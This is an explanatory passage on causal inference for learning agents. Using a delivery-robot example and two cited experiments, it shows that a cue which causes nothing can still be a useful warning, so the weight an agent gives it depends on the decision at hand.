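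Even a good experiment may not show whether the cue caused the loss in a particular run. Suppose the coin-toss test finds a loss rate of 0.2 both with the hum and without it. The hum might make no difference to any run, or it might prevent some slips and cause an equal number of others. The loss rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Kim and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same environment, and that choosing any one of them is enough for unbiased policy updates. That choice doesn't, however, establish whether the hum caused a particular slip.

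### When a harmless cue is a useful warning

Setting a harmless cue's weight to zero can also make an agent worse off. In the night-time example, the floor is wet on 22.5% of humming runs and 10% of silent ones. Suppose the robot has no water sensor and earns a fee of 0.21 per delivery. If it ignores the hum, it forecasts a gain on average, accepts every delivery and earns 0.01 per offer. If it uses the hum, it refuses deliveries offered during humming, which would lose 0.015 on average, and accepts silent ones, which gain 0.11 on average. A fifth of the offers come in silence, so it earns 0.022 per offer.

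The coin-toss test would correctly show that the hum has no effect on losses. But tossing the coin also breaks the link between the hum and the time of day, so the test can't show whether the hum is a useful warning on the usual timetable. The owners need records from ordinary days to find that out.

In another experiment by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, agents learned from past decisions about medical doses, prices and advertising bids. The best choice depended on a hidden factor, such as a patient's sensitivity to a drug. Some agents also received a noisy signal of this factor. The signal itself had no effect on the reward, but agents that received it earned an average reward of 0.712, 65% more than the 0.432 earned by agents without it. A designer who removed every input that doesn't cause the reward would have lost this improvement.

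The right weight therefore depends on the decision. A robot deciding whether to accept a delivery on the usual timetable should give the hum a weight of −0.125. When deciding whether to switch the fan off, it should use a weight of 0, because the floor would be just as wet at midday without the hum.
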